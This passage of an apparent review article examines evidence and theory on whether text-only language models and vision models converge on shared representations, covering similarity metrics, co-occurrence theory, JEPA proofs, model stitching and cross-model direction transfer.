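$$w=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lvert\ln d_A-\ln d_B\rvert}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, after putting both on a common scale, and a smaller $\tau$ is stricter. With $\tau=1$, the neighbour score kept 86% of its original value and the tree score 83%. With $\tau=0.1$, they kept 39% and 35%, and with $\tau=0.01$, both kept less than 6%. The last drop is unsurprising, because at that setting a 1% mismatch cuts a link's weight to about 0.37. More importantly, the trend with capability also flattened as the test became stricter. More capable models agreed more about which items belong together, but it was much less clear that they agreed more about how far apart the items are.

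Shi and colleagues tested whether the models agree on the order of all the distances and differ only in how they stretch them. For 136 vision–language pairs, they first used a straight line to convert one model's squared distances into the other's, then allowed any curve that never falls. The curve typically explained only about another 0.1% of the mismatch or less, so the models must also disagree about the order of many distances.

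### Whether calibration goes too far

Shi and colleagues also questioned the calibration, which takes its threshold from the highest-scoring layer pair in each shuffle. With CKA, that tends to be the pair whose vectors spread across the most directions, which may not be the pair with the best real match. If that pair's chance level rises faster than the real score as models get bigger, calibration can remove a trend or even reverse it.

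In some families of language models, calibration weakened or reversed the trend with size. Across three sizes of Meta's first LLaMA models, the rank correlation between size and CKA fell from 0.68 to −0.85. In the BLOOMZ family it fell from 0.89 to −0.02, but in Pythia it barely changed, from 0.93 to 0.89. When Shi and colleagues chose the middle or last layer in advance and prepared the vectors as Huh and colleagues had, the trend kept its direction after calibration in all four families they tested. They conclude that convergence of the whole arrangement remains an open question.

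That seems right, but their results don't restore the original claim. Two of the four model families had only three sizes each, too few to establish a trend. The groups' results also conflict on the version of CKA with a built-in bias correction. Its average chance level is zero for every layer pair, so calibration should hardly affect its trend. Shi and colleagues found that calibration had little effect within each family, whereas Gröger and colleagues saw the trend vanish when they compared models across families.

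Even the neighbour score depends on how researchers prepare the vectors. Huh and colleagues capped extreme values before scaling every vector to the same length. When Shi and colleagues skipped the capping, the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models reversed from 0.84 to −0.92 for the neighbour score, and from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA. The trend is weak support for a claim about reality because a routine preparation step can reverse it.

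### What the models share at each level

Koepke and colleagues compared coarse and fine agreement more directly on ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. They again had Gemini write detailed captions. They used the agreement between good vision models given the same photographs as a realistic maximum. Vision–language pairs reached 83% to 92% of that maximum when measured by CKA, but only 51% to 58% when measured by RSA.

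The gap arises because a few main directions of variation dominate CKA, while RSA weights every pair of photographs equally. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions in DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA, the RSA score was 0.75. Adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. The other directions weren't just noise, because they were similar between two vision models and between two language models. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words.

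Koepke and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of model share coarse structure but organise fine detail differently. One of their results fits this conclusion less well. Within a single category, where the differences are finest, vision–language pairs reached 77% to 85% of the ceiling in RSA, compared with 51% to 58% for the whole collection. Given detailed descriptions, a text-only model can evidently arrange photographs of one kind of dog in a similar way to a vision model. However, Gemini wrote those descriptions from the photographs, so the result shows that a language model can use visual detail provided in words, not that it can supply the detail itself.

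Text-only and vision-trained models group broad kinds of things in similar ways. This coarse similarity is well established and survives shuffling, larger galleries and different choices of model. Among older models, the more capable ones also agreed more closely. It is uncertain whether this trend continues in newer models, because the result depends on the benchmark, the captions and how the vectors are prepared.

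Nobody has shown that the two kinds of model are converging on fine-grained similarities between items. A text-only model and a vision-trained model agree on an item's closest neighbours more often than chance, but far less often than two vision models or two language models do. Stronger language models haven't clearly closed the gap. Both kinds of model separate cars from dogs, but which other car they place closest to a given car still depends on whether they learned from pictures or text.

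## Why text might carry the structure of the world

Text-only models are not trained on images, so any structure they share with vision models must come from text. Huh and colleagues give a mathematical argument for how text could provide that structure, based on which things tend to occur near each other.

### One world observed in two ways

Huh and colleagues model the world as a sequence of separate events. A camera turns each event into a picture, and a writer turns it into a sentence. The crucial assumption is that observation is one-to-one, meaning that each event always gives the same picture and the same sentence, and no two events share a picture or a sentence.

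A model then learns from pairs of observations. Some pairs come from nearby moments and others from random points in the sequence, and the model has to tell which kind it has been given. Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that observations $a$ and $b$ turn up close together, and let $P(a)$ and $P(b)$ be how common each one is. The best possible estimate of the log odds that a pair is a nearby one is

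$$\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where $c$ depends only on the proportion of nearby pairs in the training data. The fraction compares how often $a$ and $b$ occur together with how often they would by chance. Its logarithm is their pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is positive for things that keep company, zero for unrelated things and negative for things that avoid each other.

Suppose the model makes its estimate by taking the inner product of two vectors, $f(a)$ and $f(b)$. If the model is trained perfectly, $\langle f(a),f(b)\rangle=\mathrm{PMI}(a,b)+c$, where PMI is pointwise mutual information and $c$ is a constant. The model's similarity structure is then a table of co-occurrence statistics.

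Because every event has exactly one picture, two pictures occur together exactly as often as the two events do. The same is true of sentences. If $x$ is the picture of event $z$ and $y$ is its sentence, then

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x_a,x_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(z_a,z_b)=\mathrm{PMI}(y_a,y_b)$$

A model trained on the pictures and a model trained on the sentences therefore learn the same similarities, apart from a constant, even though they share no data.

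A long row of red, orange and blue tiles gives a small example. The table shows how often each colour is next to each of the others, counting every pair of neighbouring tiles in both directions.

| | red | orange | blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 14 | 12 | 4 |
| orange | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| blue | 4 | 6 | 20 |

There are 90 pairs and each colour accounts for a third of them, so chance would put 10 in every cell. The PMI of red and orange is $\ln(12/10)\approx0.18$, and that of red and blue is $\ln(4/10)\approx-0.92$. The squared distance between two vectors is the inner product of each with itself, added together, minus twice their inner product with each other. The constants cancel, which leaves a formula in the counts $n$ alone:

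$$d(a,b)^2=\ln\frac{n_{aa}\,n_{bb}}{n_{ab}^2}$$

Red and orange are then 0.39 apart, orange and blue 1.38, and red and blue 1.69, so orange lies almost on the line from red to blue. If a writer writes down the colour word for each tile in order, the words have the same counts as the tiles and therefore the same distances. A model trained on this list would place "orange" between "red" and "blue" without any information about what the tiles look like.

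The mathematical argument is incomplete because inner products can't reproduce every possible table of numbers. Huh and colleagues prove that an exact fit exists in a sufficiently "smooth" world, but their proof relies on the severe condition that no two different events occur together more often than chance. Even the row of tiles breaks this condition, since red and orange are neighbours 12 times instead of the 10 expected by chance. An exact fit exists for the tiles anyway, but the proof doesn't guarantee one for a realistic world.

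### Colours in photographs and in sentences

Huh and colleagues also tried the idea on real colours. They sampled 300,000 pairs of pixels, at most four pixels apart, from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They sorted the pixel colours into bins and treated the bins as unrelated labels, so the method had no information about which colours have similar red, green and blue values. They then calculated the PMI of every pair of bins and looked for a three-dimensional layout in which colours with high PMI were close together.

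For text, they took 20 colour words from the same naming survey that Abdou and colleagues used. They put each word into three short sentences and read its vector from two language models, RoBERTa and SimCSE. For each model, they made a three-dimensional layout from the distances between the vectors. They didn't fit a linear formula from the vectors to CIELAB because it would easily overfit with only 20 words. Both the pixel layout and the word layouts looked roughly like CIELAB.

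They rotated, shifted, scaled and, if necessary, mirrored each layout to fit CIELAB, then compared the layouts by eye. The fitting adjusts seven numbers, while 20 words in three dimensions have 60 coordinates, so the fitting alone is unlikely to have produced the match.

The demonstration is a weaker test of the argument than it seems, because the pixels and the words don't record the same events. A red pixel is often near an orange one because shading changes gradually across a surface. The words "red" and "orange" appear together for other reasons, such as when a writer describes a sunset or lists paints. The argument predicts equal statistics only when both models learn from the same sequence of events. Still, the result suggests that quite different kinds of co-occurrence can produce similar colour layouts.

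### Captions that leave things out

Real captions aren't one-to-one with scenes. Suppose the writer walking along the row of tiles uses "red" for the orange tiles too. The text now has only two words, and "red" is next to "red" 50 times, "red" next to "blue" 10 times, and "blue" next to "blue" 20 times. The distance between the two words is 1.52, which preserves the contrast between warm tiles and blue ones. The difference between red and orange is lost, and more text from this writer wouldn't restore it. Real vision and language models similarly agree more on broad groups than on fine distinctions.

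Selective omission is worse, because it can distort the layout as well as blur it. Suppose the writer uses all three words but records only 4 of the 12 cases of red beside orange, because the rest seem too ordinary to mention. The formula now puts "orange" closer to "blue" (still 1.38 apart) than to "red" (now 1.53 apart).

*Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) points out that people rarely write that bananas are yellow or that dogs have heads. People tend to mention a feature when it is unusual, so a model that learns from word counts can misjudge what is typical.

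Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof applies only when observations correspond one-to-one with the underlying events, but leave open whether this limits alignment in practice. Koepke and colleagues argue that it does, because longer captions improved alignment only up to a point. They describe text-only and vision-trained models as differently organised maps that can be translated into each other.

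A newer theory drops the one-to-one assumption and predicts partial similarity. Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, suppose that sentences and images are built in levels, from abstract meaning at the top to words or pixels at the bottom. Two languages, or a picture and its caption, share the upper levels but have different rules for the lower ones. The researchers generated artificial languages this way and trained small networks to predict the next symbol.

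Translated sentences had the most similar representations in the middle layers, where the networks had worked out the shared upper levels. The similarity was never complete, because a network still needs the surface details to predict the next symbol. It was also weaker when the languages shared fewer levels. The same pattern appeared between two networks trained separately, one on each language. Doshi and colleagues found a similar pattern across the layers of a real model given English and Polish sentences. They say the theory also covers images and captions, but these experiments used only languages.

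### Circles, lines and maps from word counts

A text-only model could share structure with a vision model without having any shape like a circle or a map. Karkada and colleagues explain where these shapes come from. Their theory starts with word2vec and similar methods, which give each word one fixed vector. The inner product of two word vectors approximates the PMI of the two words, which Huh and colleagues also use in their idealised argument.

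Take the twelve months, and suppose that how often two months appear together depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and March then have the same PMI as June and August. Each row of the PMI table is the row above it shifted by one place. The main directions of variation in such a table are always waves that fit into the year a whole number of times. The slowest wave comes as a pair, a cosine and a sine, which give month $m$ the position

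$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi m}{12}\right)$$

These points form a circle, with the months in calendar order. Faster waves add smaller ripples in additional dimensions. Historical years don't wrap around, so their slowest waves trace an open curve. Places vary in two directions, and their slowest waves run across the map.

Karkada and colleagues tested this on 2.72 billion words of English Wikipedia. The co-occurrence of two months did depend almost entirely on the interval between them. The predicted shapes appeared in the word vectors and also inside Gemma 2 2B, a text-only language model. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres, and this assumption reproduced the broad patterns in the vectors reasonably well. The exceptions came from peculiarities of text. The curve of years had kinks at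 the two world wars, which many articles discuss. The strongest pattern among the states in Gemma reflected whether a state's name had two tokens, as in "New York".

The theory also explains why a linear probe can read coordinates from such vectors. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line, and each faster wave makes the approximation finer. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the squared error that shrinks in proportion to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of directions the probe uses and $D$ is the number of dimensions being mapped. Halving the bound takes about twice as many directions for a timeline ($D=1$) but four times as many for a map ($D=2$). Broad regions should therefore be easy to read and exact positions hard to read, as is the case in Llama-2.

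Their most informative experiment removed the direct evidence of how the months relate by setting the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the level expected by chance. The months' vectors still formed a circle in the right order, because thousands of other words carry information about the seasons. "Ski", for example, appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Adding ten seasonal words to the twelve months was enough to restore the order, but adding the number words "one" to "seventeen" wasn't. A few missing or misleading facts therefore do little damage to a structure that many other words support.

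This partly answers the problem of omission. Nobody has to write that bananas are yellow if enough other sentences connect bananas with yellow things. Such indirect evidence helps only when the missing information affects many other words, as the season does. The exact shade of a particular car probably affects almost none.

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) extends the same approach to categories. It assumes that words close together in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns under broader nouns, appear together more often. Measured co-occurrence falls quickly with distance in the hierarchy, and the paper derives tree-like arrangements of word vectors from this pattern. Vectors with more dimensions capture finer branches.

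The theory is less well supported for colour. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) found that an OpenAI text-embedding model arranges colour words in a loop, in the order red, purple, blue, green, yellow, orange and back to red. The physical spectrum is a line with red at one end and violet at the other, but people see the two ends as similar, so the loop suggests that text carries information about how colours look as well as about wavelengths. Karkada and colleagues mention such colour wheels as a likely application of their theory, but their measurements cover months, years and states. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) cautions that the similarity of colours may correspond only imperfectly to how often their names appear together.

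### Training on two observations of one scene

Karkada and colleagues explain the geometry of text but do not compare it with that of images. In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved when two separately trained models must agree, in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, learns from pairs of inputs that the researcher treats as belonging together. Training pulls the vectors for the two inputs in each pair towards each other, and a second term in the training objective stops the network from giving every input the same vector.

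Suppose one JEPA learns from pictures and another from text. The theorem states that if $f_{\text{image}}$ and $f_{\text{text}}$ are the trained networks, and $x$ and $y$ are the picture and the text of the same state of the world, then

$$f_{\text{image}}(x)=Q\,f_{\text{text}}(y)$$

for a single rotation $Q$ (possibly with a reflection) that works for every state. The proof is short. If a picture and a text are just two names for the same state, and both networks learn that the same states belong together, then both are solving one problem in different notation. Their solutions can differ only as much as solutions to that one problem can.

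The theorem needs strong assumptions. It assumes that the world has a finite number of states, that each picture or text identifies exactly one of them, and that the training pairs in both modalities connect the same states equally often. It also assumes that training finds the best possible solution and that this solution is unique apart from rotation. When the pairs differ between modalities, a second theorem limits the disagreement, and the limit is looser the more the pairs differ.

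An extension relaxes half of the one-to-one assumption by allowing a scene to have many captions, as long as each caption still identifies a single scene. Balestriero and LeCun call two independent observations of a scene, such as captions by two different people, "good views". Two crops of one photograph, or two copies of a caption with different words hidden, are "bad views" because they also share a viewpoint or a choice of words. A network trained on bad views may use some of its dimensions to record these shared details, which no rotation can match to anything in the other modality.

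Next-word prediction resembles training on bad views, because it pairs the beginning of a text with the word that follows, and both come from the same author and document. Style and phrasing help to predict the next word, so training encourages the model to represent them. The best solution is also less constrained, since it fixes the vectors only up to an invertible linear map. Such a map can stretch some directions and squash others, so distances between vectors could differ even between two perfect next-word predictors. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that their theorems don't strictly cover next-word prediction, and treat its weaker alignment as something to test.

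Their cleanest test used photographs from Flickr with five human captions each. They trained the same kind of text network on these captions in different ways and compared each version with DINOv2 using the ten-neighbour score. Pairing different captions of the same photograph gave 0.232, pairing altered copies of one caption gave 0.132, and next-word prediction gave 0.122. Placing two captions of the same photograph one after the other raised the next-word prediction score only to 0.132. Grouping captions by photograph therefore isn't enough, and how training uses that grouping matters more.

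The best-known result comes from a text network with 109 million parameters, trained on the texts of 940 million web images. The table compares it with other text models using the same score on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, so the doubts about small galleries apply too.

| Text model | Training | Score with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Text JEPA, 109 million parameters | Different texts about one image | 0.184 |
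| Qwen2.5-72B | Next word | 0.154 |
| Llama-3-70B | Next word | 0.151 |
| Same 109-million-parameter design | Next word, on the JEPA's texts | 0.111 |
| Same 109-million-parameter design | Altered copies of one text | 0.088 |

The small network beat a model more than 600 times its size. The 0.184 is an average of three training runs. A fourth run, with a different setting, reached only 0.121, and the average of all four is 0.168.

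The network never received an image, but much of its training text was written by LLaVA, a model that sees images through CLIP. Each web image came with its alt-text (the description attached to the image on its web page) and two LLaVA captions. In a smaller experiment, using all three texts gave a score of 0.107. When Balestriero and LeCun replaced the LLaVA captions with a text-only model's paraphrase of the alt-text, the score was 0.060, hardly better than the 0.055 from altered copies of the alt-text alone. A paraphrase isn't a second observation of the scene, so the theory doesn't predict a large gain from it. The network's advantage over Qwen2.5-72B is therefore weak evidence about what ordinary text contains. The comparisons on identical texts are better evidence that the choice of pairs matters.

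None of these experiments fully meets the conditions of the theorem. DINOv2 learned from crops of single photographs, which count as bad views. Balestriero and LeCun therefore also used short videos, where different frames provide good views for the image network. The score was 0.067 with good views on both sides, 0.059 with good views only for text, 0.043 with good views only for images, and 0.039 with neither. The theory predicts this ranking, but the scores are far from the perfect agreement in the theorem.

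Ziyin and Chuang (2025), in *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, had already proved perfect agreement in a different setting, simplified networks that perform only linear operations. Two such networks trained on different data can end up with the same representation up to a rotation. In their proof, the agreement comes from the usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, which leads to matching solutions even though many equally good ones don't match. They also list six ways the agreement can break down.

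### Three sources of structure in text

A text-only model could learn the structure of the world in at least three ways. Related words appear near each other, as in the theory of Karkada and colleagues. People describe scenes they have perceived. People also write down measurements, such as a town's latitude and longitude in an encyclopedia or a colour's hex code on a web page.

These sources overlap. "The sky was orange over the red roofs" describes a scene and also adds one to the count of "orange" near "red". Co-occurrence is a form in which text stores information that came from perception and measurement. *Generative Emergent Communication* (2025) bases its whole account on perception. It treats each sentence as a sample from a distribution that depends on what the members of a society have sensed and done, so a language model indirectly models their experience. This is more a way of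 describing text than evidence about it, but it explains why word counts might reflect the world.

Measurements should be the easiest source to isolate, because coordinates and colour codes have recognisable formats. Researchers could train two identical models, one on ordinary text and one on the same text with every coordinate and colour code removed, and compare their maps and colour layouts. If these barely differed, the models didn't need the measurements to form them. The experiment on the months already shows that this kind of deletion is informative.

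Without such an experiment, the pattern of errors offers some evidence. A model that had memorised coordinates should place towns accurately within a country as well as in the right country. Barenholtz found that Llama-2 outperformed fixed word vectors mostly by putting places in the right country, which is what richer word associations would produce. For places, this favours associations over memorised coordinates, but it doesn't show that associations are the only source. Llama-2 also differs from the fixed vectors in its design and amount of training text, and the comparison can't separate these effects.

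In controlled training, models can learn a layout without written coordinates. In *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?*, models learned only the distances and directions between places, then predicted them almost perfectly for pairs not seen in training. Training on questions and answers made the predictions more accurate but the internal map blurrier, so good answers don't guarantee a good map. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* compares models given location as a continuous encoding with models given it as written numbers, and reports that coordinates were at least as easy to read from the first group. Both studies still supplied measurements, either as distances or as encoded positions.

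Colour codes are harder to rule out as the source of what models know about colour. Marjieh and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on the perceptual information in language, but their prompts gave colours as hex codes, which are themselves measurements. Patel and Pavlick's test with a rotated colour space rules out simple recall of each name's code. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) discusses this test as evidence that models represent relations between colours. But GPT-3 might have learned those relations from codes. A model that has memorised the usual codes for red, orange and blue has enough information to work out that orange is closer to red than to blue.

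Errors in a model's colour layout could also help show what kind of text it was learned from. A layout learned mainly from colour codes should resemble the spacing of red, green and blue values, while one learned from descriptions should be closer to people's similarity judgements. A layout learned from word use should have distortions that follow usage, such as the weaker match that Abdou and colleagues found for colour words common in fixed phrases.

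Perception is the hardest source to isolate, because nearly everyone who writes can also see, hear or touch. Researchers can, however, vary how closely the text follows a scene. When Balestriero and LeCun trained networks on altered copies of single texts, LLaVA's literal captions scored 0.092 and alt-texts scored 0.056. Text that describes what is visible evidently carries more of the structure that vision models have. Researchers could also use text by writers who lack the relevant sense, such as people blind from birth writing about colour, although much of what they write will draw on what sighted people have told them.

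## Experiments that connect one model's representations to another's

Researchers can test whether one model can use another's representations by translating the other model's vectors into its space and running it on the result. If a language model can name the animal in a photograph that it received only as translated vectors, its later layers must be able to use information from the image. A similarity score between the two models' vectors can't show this, because the part that matches might have no effect on what either model does.

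### Model stitching

The usual method is called model stitching. Researchers take the first layers of one model (the sender) and the last layers of another (the receiver) and join them with a small extra layer, often linear. They train only this extra layer. If the combined network does about as well as the receiver alone, they consider the two models compatible.

Training the joint can create the match that it is supposed to detect. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) joined a sender that had learned to sort patches of plain colour to a receiver that had learned to recognise grey handwritten digits. They trained and tested the joint on patches of colour, so the input contained no digits. The combined network still got every answer right, while the receiver alone scored 99% on digits. Random noise worked too, as long as it formed ten clusters. The joint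 only had to learn ten associations, such as red with 0 and green with 1, and turn each colour into a vector that the receiver already treated as that digit. Smith and colleagues also joined a network trained on bird song to one trained on photographs.

*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) describes joints trained on the final output alone as too "forgiving" and proposes also training them to reproduce the receiver's activity in the later layers. A simpler safeguard is to test the joint on concepts missing from its training, which it can translate only if it has learned a shared arrangement rather than individual associations. Restricting the joint to a rotation also helps, because a rotation can't move one concept without moving the rest.

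### A linear map from pictures to text

An early test of this kind used GPT-J, a text-only language model with six billion parameters. In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) trained a linear map from an image encoder (a network that turns pictures into vectors) to the input of GPT-J. The map produced vectors like the ones GPT-J receives for words, but they didn't match actual words. The researchers trained the map on about three million captioned images and left both models unchanged. They had GPT-J complete the phrase "A picture of".

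The compared encoders differed in how much language their training involved. The caption score in the table is higher when captions use accurate, informative words. The last column is based on photographs of 50 kinds of animal.

| Image encoder | Language in its training | Caption score | Captions naming the right animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 54.9 | 59% |
| NF-ResNet50 | Category labels | 36.2 | 43% |
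| BEIT | None | 22.3 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | None | 4.8 | 0.4% |

BEIT, which learned by filling in hidden parts of pictures, mostly conveyed the general category of what was in a picture. When its captions named the wrong animal, that animal shared about 62% of the right one's listed properties, such as having stripes or claws, compared with 59% for CLIP's mistakes. This general information didn't help GPT-J answer questions about pictures. After four worked examples, GPT-J answered 31.7% of them correctly with BEIT's vectors and 37.0% with no picture.

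When Merullo and colleagues used a version of BEIT with further training on category labels, the caption score rose from 22.3 to 51.0. Both versions had the same design and were trained on the same pictures, so the labels are the most likely cause.

It is harder to tell how much the map itself contributed. The map for BEIT had about four million weights and learned from human captions, which probably mentioned most of the animals in the test. The untrained encoder's near-zero scores show that the map needed useful visual information to succeed, but not that BEIT and GPT-J had already arranged that information in the same way, since an untrained encoder has little useful information to arrange.

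### Matching without paired examples

A method that is given no matched pictures and words can't memorise which go together. In *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) represented each category by the average vector of its pictures in a vision model and the average vector of several phrases naming it in a language model. Without using the labels, they then looked for the pairing that made the two similarity structures agree best, as Kawakita and colleagues had done with colours. If cats are close to dogs and far from aeroplanes in both models, pairing the cat pictures with the word "aeroplane" makes the match worse.

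Ten categories allow 3,628,800 pairings, few enough for a computer to check every one. With DINOv2, the best pairing was right for 80% of the categories in one set of photographs and for all ten in another. Random pairing would get 10% right. The researchers also sorted unlabelled pictures into ten clusters and matched the clusters to words. This classified up to 51.1% of the pictures correctly.

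Larger sets were much harder to match. Schnaus and colleagues used the correct pairing to select categories that the two models arranged alike, then tested whether their method could recover that pairing. It did well mainly on sets of fewer than 40 categories. The two models therefore share enough structure to match some concepts, but the researchers needed the correct pairing to identify them. A nearly optimal pairing can also be mostly wrong. On one ten-category problem, a standard approximate method matched 38% of the categories correctly on average, while the exact solution matched all of them. Koepke and colleagues object that results from such restricted settings don't scale to real-world data.

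Two studies from late 2026 report progress in matching individual pictures and texts. Both measure error as the average share of wrong items placed closer than the right one, so guessing would score 0.5. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) reports an average error of 0.154 on captioned photographs, compared with 0.223 for an earlier method. CLIP, which was trained on matched pairs, scored 0.0006. In *From Pairwise to Collective* (2026), Yin, Mao and colleagues found that matching one vision model to one language model failed in 68 of 105 attempts. When they first pooled several vision models and several language models, every pair succeeded and the average error fell from 0.146 to 0.010. Pooling may help because the quirks of individual models partly cancel out.

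With an error of 0.010, about ten wrong items would still rank ahead of the right one in a collection of a thousand, and about ten thousand would in a collection of a million. This is consistent with models that agree on broad categories but disagree on details.

Unpaired matching works best between models of the same kind. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) translated vectors between models that turn whole texts into vectors. They trained the translator so that its output resembled the target model's real vectors, returned to the starting point when translated back, and preserved the similarities between texts. Between models built on different underlying networks, 82% to 100% of translated vectors were closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. On medical records, which were unlike the training texts, the range was 1% to 60%.

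Jha and colleagues limit their hypothesis to models with the same training objective and the same type of data. Outside those limits, they tested only translation to and from CLIP's text vectors, where accuracy ranged from 0% to 72%. They used a million texts per model and kept the best of several training runs. When they used only 10,000 texts from one of the models, accuracy in one test fell from 92% to 1%. Their results are strong evidence that text models share a detailed structure, but little evidence about vision models.

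### Directions defined by their effects

In November 2026, Murphy and Brostow asked whether models also agree on how changes to their vectors affect their output. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, they looked for the direction, at a given layer, that most increases a model's tendency to produce each word. A language model scores word $t$ by comparing its final state with a fixed vector $u_t$. The matrix $J_\ell$, averaged over many texts, records how a small change at layer $\ell$ alters that final state. The direction for the word is then

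$$v_t=J_\ell^{\top}u_t$$

On average, a small push along $v_{\text{elephant}}$ raises the probability of "elephant" more than an equally small push in any other direction. The angles between these directions predict how a push towards one word affects the probabilities of others. For instance, a push towards "dog" should raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

Murphy and Brostow then used one set of words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and tested it on different words. Their most striking test used Qwen3-VL, a model trained on both images and text. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on 12 kinds of object whose names weren't among them. In one example, they placed two photographs of dogs side by side. They subtracted the vector for "dog" from the vector for "elephant" in the text-only model Llama 3.1, rotated the result,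 and added it to Qwen3-VL's vectors for the left half of the image. Then they asked Qwen3-VL what was in each half.

Across four language models and 24 pairs of objects, Qwen3-VL reported the new object only in the altered half of the image in 92% of tests. Using Qwen3-VL's own direction for the object worked every time, and pasting in a real photograph worked 90% of the time. A rotation fitted on shuffled words never worked. One of the four language models, Gemma 3, was also trained on images, but its inclusion doesn't explain the success, because in tests on whole images the three text-only models succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 87% for all four.

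The added vector might just force the word "elephant" into the answer. To test this, the researchers added the same kind of vector to unrelated, grey and blank images, and the new object's name appeared only 26% to 38% of the time. They also asked questions that didn't name the object, such as whether it had wheels. Where the right answers for the two objects differed, 74% of the model's answers matched the new object. When the researchers instead wrote the new object's name in the prompt, only 17% to 21% did. The vector makes the model somewhat more likely to say the new name whatever the image, but most of its effect depends on the image, and it changes more than the name.

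This is good causal evidence that a direction learned from text can work inside a model that processes images. It is weaker evidence that vision and text independently develop the same structure, because Qwen3-VL had already learned to connect pictures with words, and Murphy and Brostow calculated its visual directions from the words it uses to answer. Its ordinary image vectors shared no detectable similarity structure with the language models.

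The researchers also rotated GloVe vectors, which are built from word co-occurrence counts, into Qwen3-VL, and the model named the new object in 51% of tests. The language models' directions contain more information than these fixed vectors, but much of what they transfer may be associations between words.

### Image classifiers trained without text

Murphy and Brostow's test on image classifiers comes closer to separating vision from language. They used 19 networks trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories identified only by number. In these networks, a category's direction is the one that most raises that category's score. They fitted rotations on nearly 600 categories, none closely related to the 120 categories on which they tested the rotations.

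Transfer worked both ways for all 437 pairs of a classifier and a language model. In a classifier, a direction from a language model multiplied the odds of the target category, relative to the other categories, by about 20. On a logarithmic scale, that is 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction. In a language model, a direction from a classifier had 20% of the effect of the language model's own. The best unrestricted linear map reached only 27% and 23%, respectively, so restricting the map to a rotation reduced the effect only slightly.

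About two-thirds of the effect on a classifier was shared with closely related categories. For example, a push towards one breed of dog might also raise the scores of other breeds. Based on the part specific to the target alone, the target ranked above all its relatives in 47% of tests, compared with 29% by chance. As with BEIT, the broad category transferred more reliably than the exact one.

Murphy and Brostow call these classifiers "text-free", but the training labels may have brought human word categories into them. ImageNet's categories are nouns from the word database WordNet, and language models learn to use the same nouns. The labels are only numbers and don't indicate that a husky is more like a wolf than like a teapot, so the networks had to learn such similarities from the pictures. But the labels determined which differences the networks had to detect and which they could ignore.

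The results for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from pictures without labels or captions, suggest that this influence matters. These networks don't sort pictures into categories, so Murphy and Brostow trained a linear ImageNet classifier on top of each of 14 networks. They then compared the networks with language models on 161 category names, using a version of the neighbour score adjusted so that chance is zero.

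| Vision network | How its directions are defined | Neighbour score with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Trained throughout on labels | By their effect on the output | 0.245 |
| DINO with an added classifier | By their effect on the output | 0.140 |
| DINO design with random weights and an added classifier | By their effect on the output | 0.174 |
| DINO | By the network's ordinary vectors | 0.215 |

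As in earlier studies, DINO's ordinary vectors shared neighbours with language models. But when the match with language models was measured by effects, trained DINO networks scored lower than networks with random weights, and larger DINO networks scored lower than smaller ones. The random networks scored far above the shuffled level of 0.014, so fitting a classifier to ImageNet's categories may produce much of the match by itself.

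The main network of V-JEPA 2, a video model, learned without labels by predicting hidden parts of videos. Its directions matched those of label-trained video models well enough for each model's directions to steer the other. However, Meta had added a classifier with several layers and trained it on labelled actions, and the comparison was only with other video models, so the result doesn't show that vision models trained without labels represent effects the way language models do.

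Researchers could test more directly whether human categories explain the transfer by training classifiers on groups of pictures that no ordinary word describes, such as clusters found by an algorithm. They would then fit the rotation using the few groups that do have names. If directions from language models still transferred, human categories would be a less likely explanation.

### Prompts to see or hear

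A trained text-only model's similarity structure can still change with its instructions. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3, a text-only model, and asked it to imagine seeing or hearing what the captions described. The model wrote 128 tokens, and the researchers averaged its internal vectors over that text. They then compared the averaged vectors' neighbours with those in DINOv2 and in BEATs, a model trained only on sounds.

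The instruction to see raised the match with DINOv2 and lowered the match with BEATs, and the instruction to hear did the opposite. This happened only when the model wrote text in response. When the researchers used only the vectors from reading the caption, adding either instruction lowered the match. One caption named a Thai fried-rice dish, "Nasi goreng Pattaya". Without an instruction, the model wrote about geography, and the caption's neighbours included a lizard from Sri Lanka and a cultural centre in South Korea. When asked to imagine seeing the dish, the model wrote about rice, omelette and sauce, and the neighbours were other foods.

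Removing sensory words from the writing also lowered the match, as did adding random visual words to the captions. In a separate test, an instruction to imagine the scene raised accuracy on yes/no questions about captioned pictures from 64.8% to 67.1%. Wang and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated how much text-only models have in common with vision models. That seems right for short captions, because a model can add typical visual details from what it has learned, but not details specific to one photograph.

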